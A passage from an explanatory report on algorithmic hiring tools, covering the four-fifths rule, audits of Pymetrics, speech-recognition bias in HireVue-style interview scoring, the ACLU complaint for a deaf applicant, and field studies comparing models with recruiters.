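The four-fifths rule also weakens the pressure to check whether a test works. The 1978 Guidelines require validation only where a test has a disparate impact, so a vendor that removes the disparity also removes the legal duty to validate. Raghavan and colleagues observed that validation then becomes a business decision. A test that scored a large pool of applicants at random would meet the rule. Employers have a commercial reason to want a better test, but they may struggle to tell a weak test from a strong one if they never see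 how rejected applicants would have performed.

### De-biasing as a less discriminatory alternative

Despite these faults, the loop may also help applicants in court. Even an employer with a valid test can lose if the applicant identifies a less discriminatory alternative. Finding one used to be slow and expensive, but a vendor can cheaply try thousands of versions of a model that has many features. Raghavan and colleagues therefore suggested that de-biasing could count as the alternative practice, which would leave an employer liable for failing to use it.

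Pymetrics already applied part of this reasoning. Its data scientists were to choose the model with the least estimated bias whenever several were equally valid, according to company documents quoted by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

An employer might reply that less disparity always means less accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this is true. They measure a tool's usefulness as

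U = share of qualified applicants selected − λ × share of unqualified applicants selected

where λ is the weight the employer puts on the second kind of error. They proved that some selection with equal rates for both groups is at least as useful as the current tool whenever the tool's U is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁ ÷ n₊, λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, b₁ and b₂ are the proportions of each group that are qualified (b₁ is the larger), and n₊ and n₋ are the total numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants.

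In the earlier example, 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women were qualified, and the tool selected 80% of the qualified applicants and nobody else. With λ = 1, its U is 0.80 and U* is 0.83, so a better selection with equal selection rates must exist. That selection takes all 80 qualified people and 20 unqualified women, but this is 100 people, where the original tool selected 64. If the employer could take only 64, the best equal split would be 32 qualified men, 30 qualified women and two unqualified women, with a U of 0.76. The theorem is therefore more relevant to an early screening test, which can pass more people, than to filling a fixed number of places.

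Few real tools are nearly as accurate as this one, so the limit should seldom protect an employer. But an employer may know that a better selection exists and still lack a model that can find it. Laufer and colleagues showed that although finding the least discriminatory option can be computationally intractable, an employer with full information about the population could efficiently get very close. They also tried a simple search on a standard dataset, retraining a model on up to 100 random samples of the same records and keeping the version with the smallest gap between groups. On average, this narrowed the gap on new data without making the model less useful. The data were not from hiring, and the method helped only in some of their tests.

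Another difficulty is that once the results are known, an applicant's lawyers can always construct a rule that looks perfect on the old data, for instance by selecting exactly those people who later did well. That is no evidence that the rule would select well among future applicants. Laufer and colleagues concluded that no purely numerical definition would work, and that a court must ask whether the alternative could reasonably have been expected to perform better.

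Later work deals with how much searching is enough. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes a procedure for a firm to show that it has searched sufficiently, which answers the objection that another attempt might always find something better. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) examines how a claimant with little data and limited access to the model can establish that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

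US federal policy now encourages such searches less. As Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the Justice Department's opinion requires the claimant's alternative to be equally effective. Under that standard, a de-biased model that was even slightly less accurate might not qualify. The EEOC's proposal to withdraw the Guidelines has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, vendors will lose the official source of the four-fifths target.

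### The outside audit of Pymetrics

Until 2020, outsiders mostly had to rely on vendors' own accounts of what their software did. That summer, Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited Pymetrics with the company's cooperation. They received internal documents, the code from seven completed client projects, and the data from one of those projects. They did not tell Pymetrics in advance what they would test.

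The code calculated impact ratios correctly for men and women and for five racial categories. It used race and sex only to test models, not to train them. The auditors then tried to trick the system with fabricated data, as a client seeking approval for a biased model might. None of these attempts got approval for a model that failed the bias test. The software did not prevent an employee from releasing an untested model, but company rules required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

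The auditors also found that some groups skipped games more often than others. Pymetrics filled in the missing data with the typical value for all players, which might have distorted the test. When the auditors used other ways to fill it in, the model still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, but an employer that interviewed only the top 10% could not rely on that result.

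Wilson and colleagues concluded that Pymetrics had passed, which meant that the software did what the company said it did. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule and not to examine combinations of race and sex, such as Black women. Pymetrics was interested in such combinations, but worried that it might be sued if it accepted a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulators did not recognise. The audit also did not cover the company's annual checks on models in use, or whether the games measured anything relevant to a job. Pymetrics showed the auditors confidential validation studies, and they urged the company to publish them.

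Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, made before the auditors delivered their findings. The auditors kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. Their web page, *Algorithm Audits*, includes the contract, the budget and an agreement by Wilson not to work for a competitor. Four Pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, but the audit team alone wrote the final report to the company. Wilson and colleagues defended the payment by arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working unpaid.

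*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the US think tank Brookings, praised the audit's depth and safeguards but pointed out that the audit had not disclosed bias statistics for any finished model. Brookings was more worried about the incentives of commercial auditors, who depend on the companies they audit for future business. It thought it relevant that the academics who conducted this thorough audit had other sources of income.

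### Four million real applications

The auditors could not rule out that the bias group, which consisted of past players who had chosen to state their race and sex, differed from the people who applied for a particular job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the real applicants, using records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics provided the records but had no power to veto the findings.

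Across all positions combined, the results looked acceptable. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90. Researchers at Pymetrics had earlier reported a similar finding. But the Guidelines apply to each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

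Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains how combining results across jobs can hide a racial disparity in one of them. Suppose equal numbers of people apply for warehouse and finance jobs. The software recommends 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, but 50% of white applicants for each. The ratio of the Black recommendation rate to the white rate is 0.90 for both jobs combined, but 0.60 for finance.

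These results do not contradict the audit, because models can pass a test on past players and fail with a different set of applicants, which was the auditors' concern. Some of the failures may also be due to chance. Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant, so a job with a true ratio of 0.85 and few applicants could be flagged by chance. But they probably also missed some disparities, because only 40% of applicants stated their race and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 who did.

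The study does not show that the employers broke the law, because Bommasani and colleagues could not test whether the models were valid or whether less discriminatory ones were available. The study also does not establish the Stanford HAI summary's claim that such tools "increase racial bias", because it did not compare them with recruiters filling the same jobs. Harver, another of the 18 vendors from 2019, now owns Pymetrics (General, 2026, *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*).

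Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, so one bad session can count against a person at several companies that use its tests. In the records, 4% of people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each decision had been independent. Bommasani and colleagues found no such excess in data from the correspondence audit by Kline, Rose and Walters, but the comparison is weak because the audit's invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so separate recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones.

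The researchers had Pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants on 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them. Because people do not apply for every job, the researchers also simulated applications to a more realistic range of positions. Applicants needed to apply for 25 positions before the chance of being rejected for all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

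## HireVue and the scoring of recorded interviews

HireVue, a company based in Utah, sells software that records applicants answering set questions without an interviewer present and can score the answers for the employer. Like Pymetrics, it checked its models against the four-fifths rule. But interview software must first transcribe the applicant's speech, which it does less accurately for some speakers than for others, whereas Pymetrics's computer games record clicks and reaction times directly.

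### From recording to score

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) gives this account of HireVue's process in its legal filing *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025). The applicant hears a question, has a fixed time to prepare, and records an answer. Speech recognition software transcribes the answer, and a second program interprets the text. A third program uses that interpretation to score the applicant on competencies such as communication. Some products also measure the voice, including its pitch and pauses, or facial movements, which HireVue analysed until 2020.

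The scoring program needs a target variable, which can be an outcome at work, such as sales, or ratings by people who watched the recordings. *AVI-Personality* (2026), a research dataset of recorded interviews, uses ratings. At least three psychologists from a group of twelve rated each participant on six personality traits, based on answers to two general questions. They also rated four of those traits from answers to questions designed to bring them out.

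Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of one rater's quirks, but not of a prejudice they all share. The survey *First Impressions* (2018) describes a set of videos that many researchers had used to train personality models. The raters favoured women on every trait except agreeableness, and also when judging whom to invite to an interview. The survey also cites evidence that people would judge others' characteristics more accurately if they ignored appearance. A model trained to reproduce such ratings will learn the raters' mistakes.

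Who appears in the training recordings also matters. *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance* (2015), an early attempt at automatic scoring, used mock interviews with 69 MIT students, all native English speakers. A model trained only on them has no examples of other accents to learn from.

The effect of such mistakes can be written as a sum:

score = ability + average error for the group + individual error

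Suppose native and non-native speakers are equally able, ability follows a bell curve, and the better half of each group is qualified. The pass mark is the native speakers' average score. The software's scoring errors are half as widely spread as ability for native speakers and as widely spread as ability for non-native speakers. If the errors average zero in both groups, half of each group passes and the impact ratio is 1, but a qualified native speaker has an 85% chance of passing and a qualified non-native speaker only 75%. If the software also lowers non-native speakers' scores by half a standard deviation of ability, only 36% of all non-native speakers pass and the impact ratio falls to 0.72. A four-fifths check would detect the lowered scores but not the wider spread of errors, and it would detect neither if the vendor did not know who the non-native speakers were.

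### The complaints about facial analysis

In September 2018, US senators Kamala Harris, Patty Murray and Elizabeth Warren wrote to the EEOC about bias in facial analysis. They asked the agency to write guidelines for employers on using the technology fairly.

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. HireVue then had more than 700 corporate customers, according to LexBlog. The company claimed to measure qualities such as "cognitive ability" and "emotional intelligence". EPIC called the results "biased, unprovable, and not replicable", as quoted by the National Law Review, and asked the FTC to restrict the technology and make HireVue disclose more about its algorithms.

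EPIC (2019) also charged that HireVue falsely denied using facial recognition. The dispute was partly over the meaning of "facial recognition", which often refers to identifying a person, while software can analyse a smile without identifying who is smiling. Because the complaint relied on consumer law, EPIC did not have to prove disparate impact. The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action on it.

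Illinois regulated the employers instead. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, passed in 2019 and in force since January 2020, requires employers that use AI to analyse recorded interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain in general terms how the software works and what characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. They must also delete a recording within 30 days if the applicant asks. The original Act did not require anyone to test the software for accuracy or bias, and it did not guarantee another kind of interview to applicants who refused. An amendment in force since 2022 requires employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they rely solely on AI analysis to decide who gets an in-person interview, so an employer can avoid reporting by having a person take part in the decision.

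### What HireVue dropped and what its auditor examined

In January 2021 HireVue announced that it no longer analysed faces. SHRM, the US association of personnel managers, reported in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* that the company had stopped in March 2020, four months after EPIC's complaint. HireVue explained that software had become better at analysing language, so "visual analysis no longer significantly added value". EPIC (2021) noted that the company also acknowledged the public outcry. HireVue's explanation is about how much facial analysis added to the predictions, and does not show whether the earlier scores were biased.

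On the same day HireVue released the results of an audit it had commissioned from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, the firm of Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of such software. HireVue's press release (2021) quoted the audit's conclusion that its "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But the auditors had examined only one assessment, for candidates early in their careers, which HireVue called a representative use case. In an article reposted by Low (2021), a writer who had seen the audit objected that it did not support a claim about all of HireVue's assessments. The audit had not covered the ones that critics had attacked, including those with facial analysis, so it provides little evidence about the applicants whose faces HireVue had scored before March 2020.

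### Glasses, bookshelves and answers in German

Other vendors continued to score video. In February 2021 journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster published a test of Retorio, a Munich start-up whose software inferred five personality traits from a recording. They changed things that should have no bearing on personality, as Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reported:

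| Change to the video | Change in the personality scores |
|---|---|
| An actress put on glasses | Less conscientious |
| The same actress wore a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
| A bookshelf or art appeared behind an Asian man | Much more conscientious, significantly less neurotic |
| The journalists darkened a video of a Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |

Changing the sound had little effect, although Retorio said it also used the audio. The broadcaster tested too few people to show which groups are disadvantaged on average, but its results suggest how a group might be. A headscarf is a proxy for religion and sex, and the background and lighting in an applicant's video may depend on income. The effect need not always be harmful, since the headscarf improved one score.

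Retorio replied that such factors count "just like in a normal job interview". This is probably true of many interviewers, but it weakens the argument that software removes their prejudices. Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger also said the company did not intend its software to be the deciding factor in hiring, according to an MIT Technology Review article copied at downes.ca. Anyone can try a similar experiment with the University of Cambridge's *Personality Machine*, an online demonstration in which a person's scores change with lighting, glasses or image filters.

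MIT Technology Review ran a cruder test on two other products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. A tester who answered in English scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competency on Curious Thing. The tester still scored 6 when answering in German, so the software must have been measuring something other than English. MyInterview rated the German speaker a 73% match for the job, according to Gizmodo.

### Whether a personality score can be repeated

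A more systematic way to test a personality score is to measure the same person twice and see whether the results are consistent, which psychologists call reliability. A test of a stable trait cannot be valid without reliability, though a reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested two products, Crystal and Humantic AI. Both infer personality from written material rather than video, but they give employers the same kind of score.

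The researchers recruited 94 graduate students at New York University and submitted their résumés and social media profiles in different forms between November 2020 and September 2021. They compared the scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put people in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For tests used to make decisions about individuals, they considered 0.90 the minimum and 0.95 desirable.

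| Comparison | Product | Range of correlations across traits |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé as PDF or plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Résumé as PDF or Word file | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |
| Résumé with or without a LinkedIn link | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 9 months apart | Humantic AI | 0.23 to 0.77 |

With a correlation of 0.23, someone in the top half by résumé has only about a 57% chance of being in the top half by LinkedIn profile, if the scores follow a bell curve, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement is expected because a résumé and a profile contain different words, but both vendors let employers compare a candidate scored from one with a candidate scored from the other. Differences caused by file format are harder to excuse. When the same résumé was submitted as a PDF instead of plain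 text, Crystal's score for "steadiness" roughly doubled for two students, from about 30 to about 60 out of 100, and roughly halved for two others.

Humantic AI had trouble with links because its software permanently associated an email address with a LinkedIn link when a résumé contained both. It then gave the same personality score to any document with that email address, even one that was otherwise blank. In one case it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a person the student had listed as a reference.

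Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither Crystal nor Humantic AI was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. They did not measure whether the scores affected hiring, and their sample was young, technically trained students, so the results are weak evidence about other applicants. Reliability sometimes differed by group. When Crystal scored LinkedIn profiles 8 to 10 months apart, the correlations for all students ranged from 0.53 to 0.87 across traits, but one correlation for the 53 men was only 0.23. The difference was much smaller when Humantic AI scored the same résumés a month apart, with a correlation for extraversion of 0.96 for all students and 0.93 for the 33 who were not native English speakers.

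### Errors in speech recognition

Now that HireVue relies on language rather than faces, the accuracy of the transcript matters more. Live interviews held by AI voice agents have the same weakness. Researchers measure it with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) measured the error rates of systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It used recorded conversations with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, cut into short clips and matched by the speaker's age and sex and the clip's length. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with rates of 27% and 15%. Black men had the highest average error rate, at 41%. If a transcript with more than half its words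 wrong is considered unusable, 23% of the clips from Black speakers had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so word choice does not explain it. Koenecke and colleagues traced it to the acoustic models, the part of each system that matches sounds to words. Error rates were higher for people whose speech had more features of African American Vernacular English. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used few of these features, their median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. A vendor that tested only Black speakers like those in Rochester could easily have missed the problem. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from three places in the east, so region may account for part of the overall gap.

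Speech recognition has since become much more accurate, but the gap between Black and white speakers remains. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, misrecognised 8.45% of Black speakers' words and 2.79% of white speakers' words. That gap of under 6 points is much smaller than the 16 points found in 2020, but the ratio of the error rates is larger, at 3.0 compared with 1.8. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had error rates of 10.25% and 9.42%, a difference that may be due to chance.

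The pass mark determines whether the shrinking gap or the growing ratio matters more. In a hypothetical example, a program gives one point for each of ten expected terms in an answer. Every applicant uses all ten, but the speech recognition software misses each term with a probability equal to its word error rate.

| Error rates used | Points needed | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
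|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 average (19% and 35%) | 7 | 90% | 51% | 0.57 |
| 2020 average (19% and 35%) | 10 | 12% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 in 2026 (2.79% and 8.45%) | 7 | 100% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 in 2026 (2.79% and 8.45%) | 10 | 75% | 41% | 0.55 |

With a lenient pass mark, better speech recognition nearly removes the disparity. An employer that interviews only the top scorers would still see a large disparity, even though all the answers were equally good. Real scoring programs do more than count terms and can often recover a lost word from context, so the true effect is probably smaller.

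Accents cause a different kind of error. On Indian-accented English, Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0%, worse than the 17.6% of a much smaller version. About half of the larger model's errors were words the speaker had never said. It transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Because that sentence is fluent, it would give a recruiter or scoring program no sign of a mistake. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest Whisper model's error rate on African accents rose to 4.2 times its previous level, while the rate on Canadian accents barely changed. This is worrying for interviews because people pause to think during them.

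These recent figures come from people reading aloud, and ordinary conversation is harder to transcribe. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home-care patients in which Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. There are fewer measurements for Native American speakers. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, found average error rates of 21% for Yakama speakers, 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers across four commercial systems. They tested the systems in 2022 with only four speakers from each group.

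None of these studies tested HireVue's transcripts or measured who got a job. They make it likely that interview software transcribes some groups' speech less accurately, but they don't show how much this changes the scores.

### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The ACLU complaint alleges that this happened to D.K., a deaf Pawnee woman who worked for the financial software company Intuit and speaks with a deaf accent. The ACLU, Public Justice and two other legal organisations filed it with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division on 19 March 2025 (Public Justice, 2025).

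D.K. had worked for Intuit each tax season since late 2019 and, the complaint says, received a bonus every year. In 2024 a manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit asked her to complete an assessment of about three hours, most of it a HireVue video interview. She requested captions typed by a person so she could follow the spoken questions. Intuit replied that HireVue had subtitles she could turn on, but she found no such option when she began and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions.

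Intuit rejected D.K. in August 2024. An email the following month advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening". She believed HireVue's software had generated this advice because of the return address and the generic wording.

The complaint claims that D.K. could not properly follow the interview questions and that the software probably could not understand her answers. To support the second claim, it cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. At that rate, an applicant in the ten-term example would reach seven points only 17% of the time.

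An earlier episode at Intuit supports the second claim indirectly. The company used software to check how closely staff followed phone scripts, and the software marked D.K. down for departing from them. She and her manager worked out that it was failing to recognise her words. According to the complaint, Intuit moved her from phone calls to written chat but did not correct the measurement.

Both companies denied the allegations. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said Intuit had not used an AI-based HireVue assessment in this hiring process. If that is correct, a faulty transcript cannot have lowered her score, but the claim about captions would remain. Neither agency appears to have announced a finding, and federal law requires the EEOC to keep such charges confidential while it investigates.

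### Why checks by race and sex miss disability

A vendor's software could pass every four-fifths check by race and sex and still fail deaf applicants. As the AI Now Institute pointed out in 2019, disability takes many forms and often goes undisclosed. US law also generally forbids employers to ask about it before making a job offer, so vendors seldom know which past applicants were disabled.

Even with complete records, the numbers would be hard to interpret. Suppose half of all non-disabled applicants pass an interview. Of 100 disabled applicants, five are deaf and the software rejects all five, but it passes 48 of the other 95. The impact ratio for disabled applicants as a whole is 0.96, close to parity, even though no deaf applicant passed. Analyzing deaf applicants separately would reveal this, but all five would be rejected by chance about 3% of the time. A vendor that checked dozens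 of small groups would expect to find a few such results even if the software treated everyone fairly.

HireVue reduced disparities in the usual way, by removing the features most closely tied to race or sex. This does not work well when the transcript is wrong, because the errors affect every feature drawn from the words.

US disability law depends less on group statistics. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids tests that screen out or tend to screen out a disabled person, unless the tests are job-related and necessary, and it requires reasonable accommodation for individuals. But applicants usually need to know that a test will cause them difficulty before they can ask for a change. D.K. knew about the missing subtitles because she had worked at Intuit for years. The company's invitation to the interview included an address for technical support but, according to the complaint, no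 mention of accommodations.

Vendors could look for this problem without applicants' medical details by paying people with different disabilities and accents to record the same answers, then comparing the transcripts and scores, much as the speech recognition studies did.

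## Field tests that compare algorithms with recruiters

Most of the evidence against hiring tools, including the complaint against HireVue, uses equal treatment as the standard. Several economists have instead compared the tools with recruiters' judgement, using real applicants.

### Managers who overrule a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) covers 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test at different times in different places. A formula turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating, which managers saw but could ignore. The data cover nearly 266,000 hires, about a third of them after testing began.

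Half of these workers left within about 99 days, and the firms paid for their training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it, after adjusting for location, hiring date and local unemployment.

The researchers then examined managers who overruled the test. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better colour whom the manager passed over, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. The manager has passed over six greens to hire the yellow, which makes six exceptions. The largest number possible is 50, from hiring five yellows over ten greens, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

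When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers hired stayed for about 6% less time. If managers had overruled the test because they learned something useful in the interview, their exceptions should have turned out well. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired there in a later month. Among them, greens stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12% longer.

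Managers were not randomly assigned to follow or ignore the test. The researchers also could not see job offers, so a manager whose green-rated applicants all declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test, although the results held where there were at least as many green-rated applicants as jobs. Hoffman and colleagues define "bias" as any preference that does not serve the employer, so the study is evidence about managers' judgement in general, not about race or sex. They also warn that managers may have more information than a test provides when the work is more complex.

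### How noise can correct a bias

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model on more complex work. A large company that was hiring software engineers trained the model on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer. Over about a year, the model scored some 40,000 applications and picked out about 800 people who it estimated had at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of them, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went to human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

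The screeners interviewed about half of the model's picks on their own. The automatic interviews added another 30%, whom the screeners would have rejected, and 37% of these passed. These added candidates were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the code they added and deleted. Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and people without referrals or elite degrees, but does not give the size of the increase in the text.

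Cowgill argues that a model trained on a company's past decisions can improve on them because recruiters are inconsistent as well as biased. Their choices vary with mood or with which recruiter gets the file, and this variation gives some disfavoured candidates a chance to prove themselves.

Suppose recruiters repeatedly choose one of two candidates to interview. Graduates of elite colleges pass 20% of the time and other graduates 60%, but the recruiters prefer elite colleges. The training data record only who got an offer, so anyone without an interview counts as a failure. The model then always picks the type with more past offers:

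| Other graduates chosen, per 100 pairs | Offers to other graduates | Offers to elite graduates | Recruiters' pass rate | Model's choice | Model's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20% | Elite | 20% |
| 20 | 12 | 16 | 28% | Elite | 20% |
| 30 | 18 | 14 | 32% | Other | 60% |

With no noise, the model copies the recruiters. With a little, it does worse than they did, because it repeats their preference and removes the lucky exceptions. With enough, it reverses the preference. In general, the model favours the disfavoured type if

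q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₂

where q is the share of pairs in which recruiters choose the disfavoured type, and p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates of the disfavoured and favoured types.

If both types pass equally often, this condition requires q to exceed one half, which is impossible when recruiters prefer the other type. Noise can therefore correct a prejudice only against people who pass more often than those the recruiters prefer. It would not have helped the women in the invented example of the word "women's", who were exactly as qualified as the men.

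Because the experiment was randomized, it is strong evidence that this model found good engineers whom the screeners missed. The evidence for why it found them is weaker. Cowgill reports that the gains came from candidates whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but in the 2020 draft the section on the role of noise is blank and some of the comparison figures are placeholders.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

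Training a model only on applicants who were interviewed avoids counting the others as failures, but the model then learns nothing about the kinds of people recruiters never interview. The model is also hard to test because outcomes are known only for the people someone selected. This is known as the selective labels problem.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) addresses both difficulties using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of those interviewed took a job there. The researchers trained two models on interviews from 2016 and 2017, then had each model choose as many applicants as the recruiters had interviewed between January 2018 and April 2019.

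One model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. As far as the researchers know, most commercial hiring algorithms work this way. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the list of the applicant's features, x̄ is the average of those features in the training data, and V records how much they have varied there. B is large for someone unlike the people interviewed so far. With a single yes-or-no feature, it simplifies to

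B = |x − x̄| ÷ √(n × x̄ × (1 − x̄))

where n is the number of past interviews and x̄ is the share of interviewees with the feature.

Suppose a firm has interviewed 2,500 people, of whom 100 had a theatre degree. It hired 8% of the theatre graduates and 15% of the others. A theatre graduate and a business graduate now apply:

| | Business graduate | Theatre graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of being hired | 0.150 | 0.080 |
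| Bonus now | 0.008 | 0.192 |
| Score now | 0.158 | 0.272 |
| Bonus after 500 more interviews with theatre graduates | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| Score then, if the predictions have not changed | 0.168 | 0.152 |

The ordinary model picks the business graduate. The model with the bonus picks the theatre graduate, because 100 interviews are weak evidence about theatre graduates. If the next 500 theatre graduates interviewed do no better, the bonus shrinks and the business graduate moves ahead. If they do well, theatre graduates' predicted chance rises and they stay ahead without needing the bonus.

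Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of the company's applicants. The models differed sharply in how many they selected:

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model without the bonus | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models roughly tripled the recruiters' success rate and selected more women. But the ordinary model selected Black and Hispanic applicants at 0.29 times the rate of everyone else, compared with 0.68 for the recruiters. An employer that compared only men and women would have missed this drop. The model with the bonus selected Black and Hispanic applicants at about twice the rate of everyone else, which under the four-fifths rule would be a warning sign of bias against the other applicants.

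Both models used race and sex as inputs, which could lead to a disparate treatment claim. When Li and colleagues removed these inputs from the model with the bonus, the Black and Hispanic share of selected applicants fell to 14%, close to their share of all applicants, and the estimated hiring rate fell slightly. They also gave the ordinary model quotas to match the mix of applicants. Its estimated hiring rate dropped to about 10%, probably because applications arrive continuously and a fixed quota forces the model to select people even when few strong candidates have applied.

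### How reliable the estimates are

The models' hiring rates in that table are estimates, because recruiters had rejected many of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues estimated their outcomes from similar applicants who did get an interview. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of some type, each one interviewed stands in for 20. The method works only if the data include everything useful that recruiters saw. That is plausible here, because recruiters worked from a standard online form and never met the applicants.

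The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot hidden talent, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the model with the bonus and 6.3% of those with low scores, a difference that chance could explain.

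The most direct check used only people who had been interviewed. The researchers took the top half as ranked by each method and looked at the people on whom the methods disagreed. The company hired 17% of those favoured only by the ordinary model and 7% of those favoured only by the recruiters' usual pattern. The model with the bonus did about as well as the ordinary model.

Neither model ran live, so each could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also chosen to interview. The target variable, whether an applicant was hired, is also the company's own decision, so it retains any prejudice among the interviewers. Job performance ratings might have revealed such prejudice, but the researchers had them for only 180 of the people hired. Among those 180, the recruiters' favourites were less likely to earn top ratings.

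### Who applies, and how people score them

A tool can also change who completes an application. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two field experiments on recruitment in technology. Women were less likely than men to complete an application, but the gap narrowed when AI assessed applicants. A survey suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from people.

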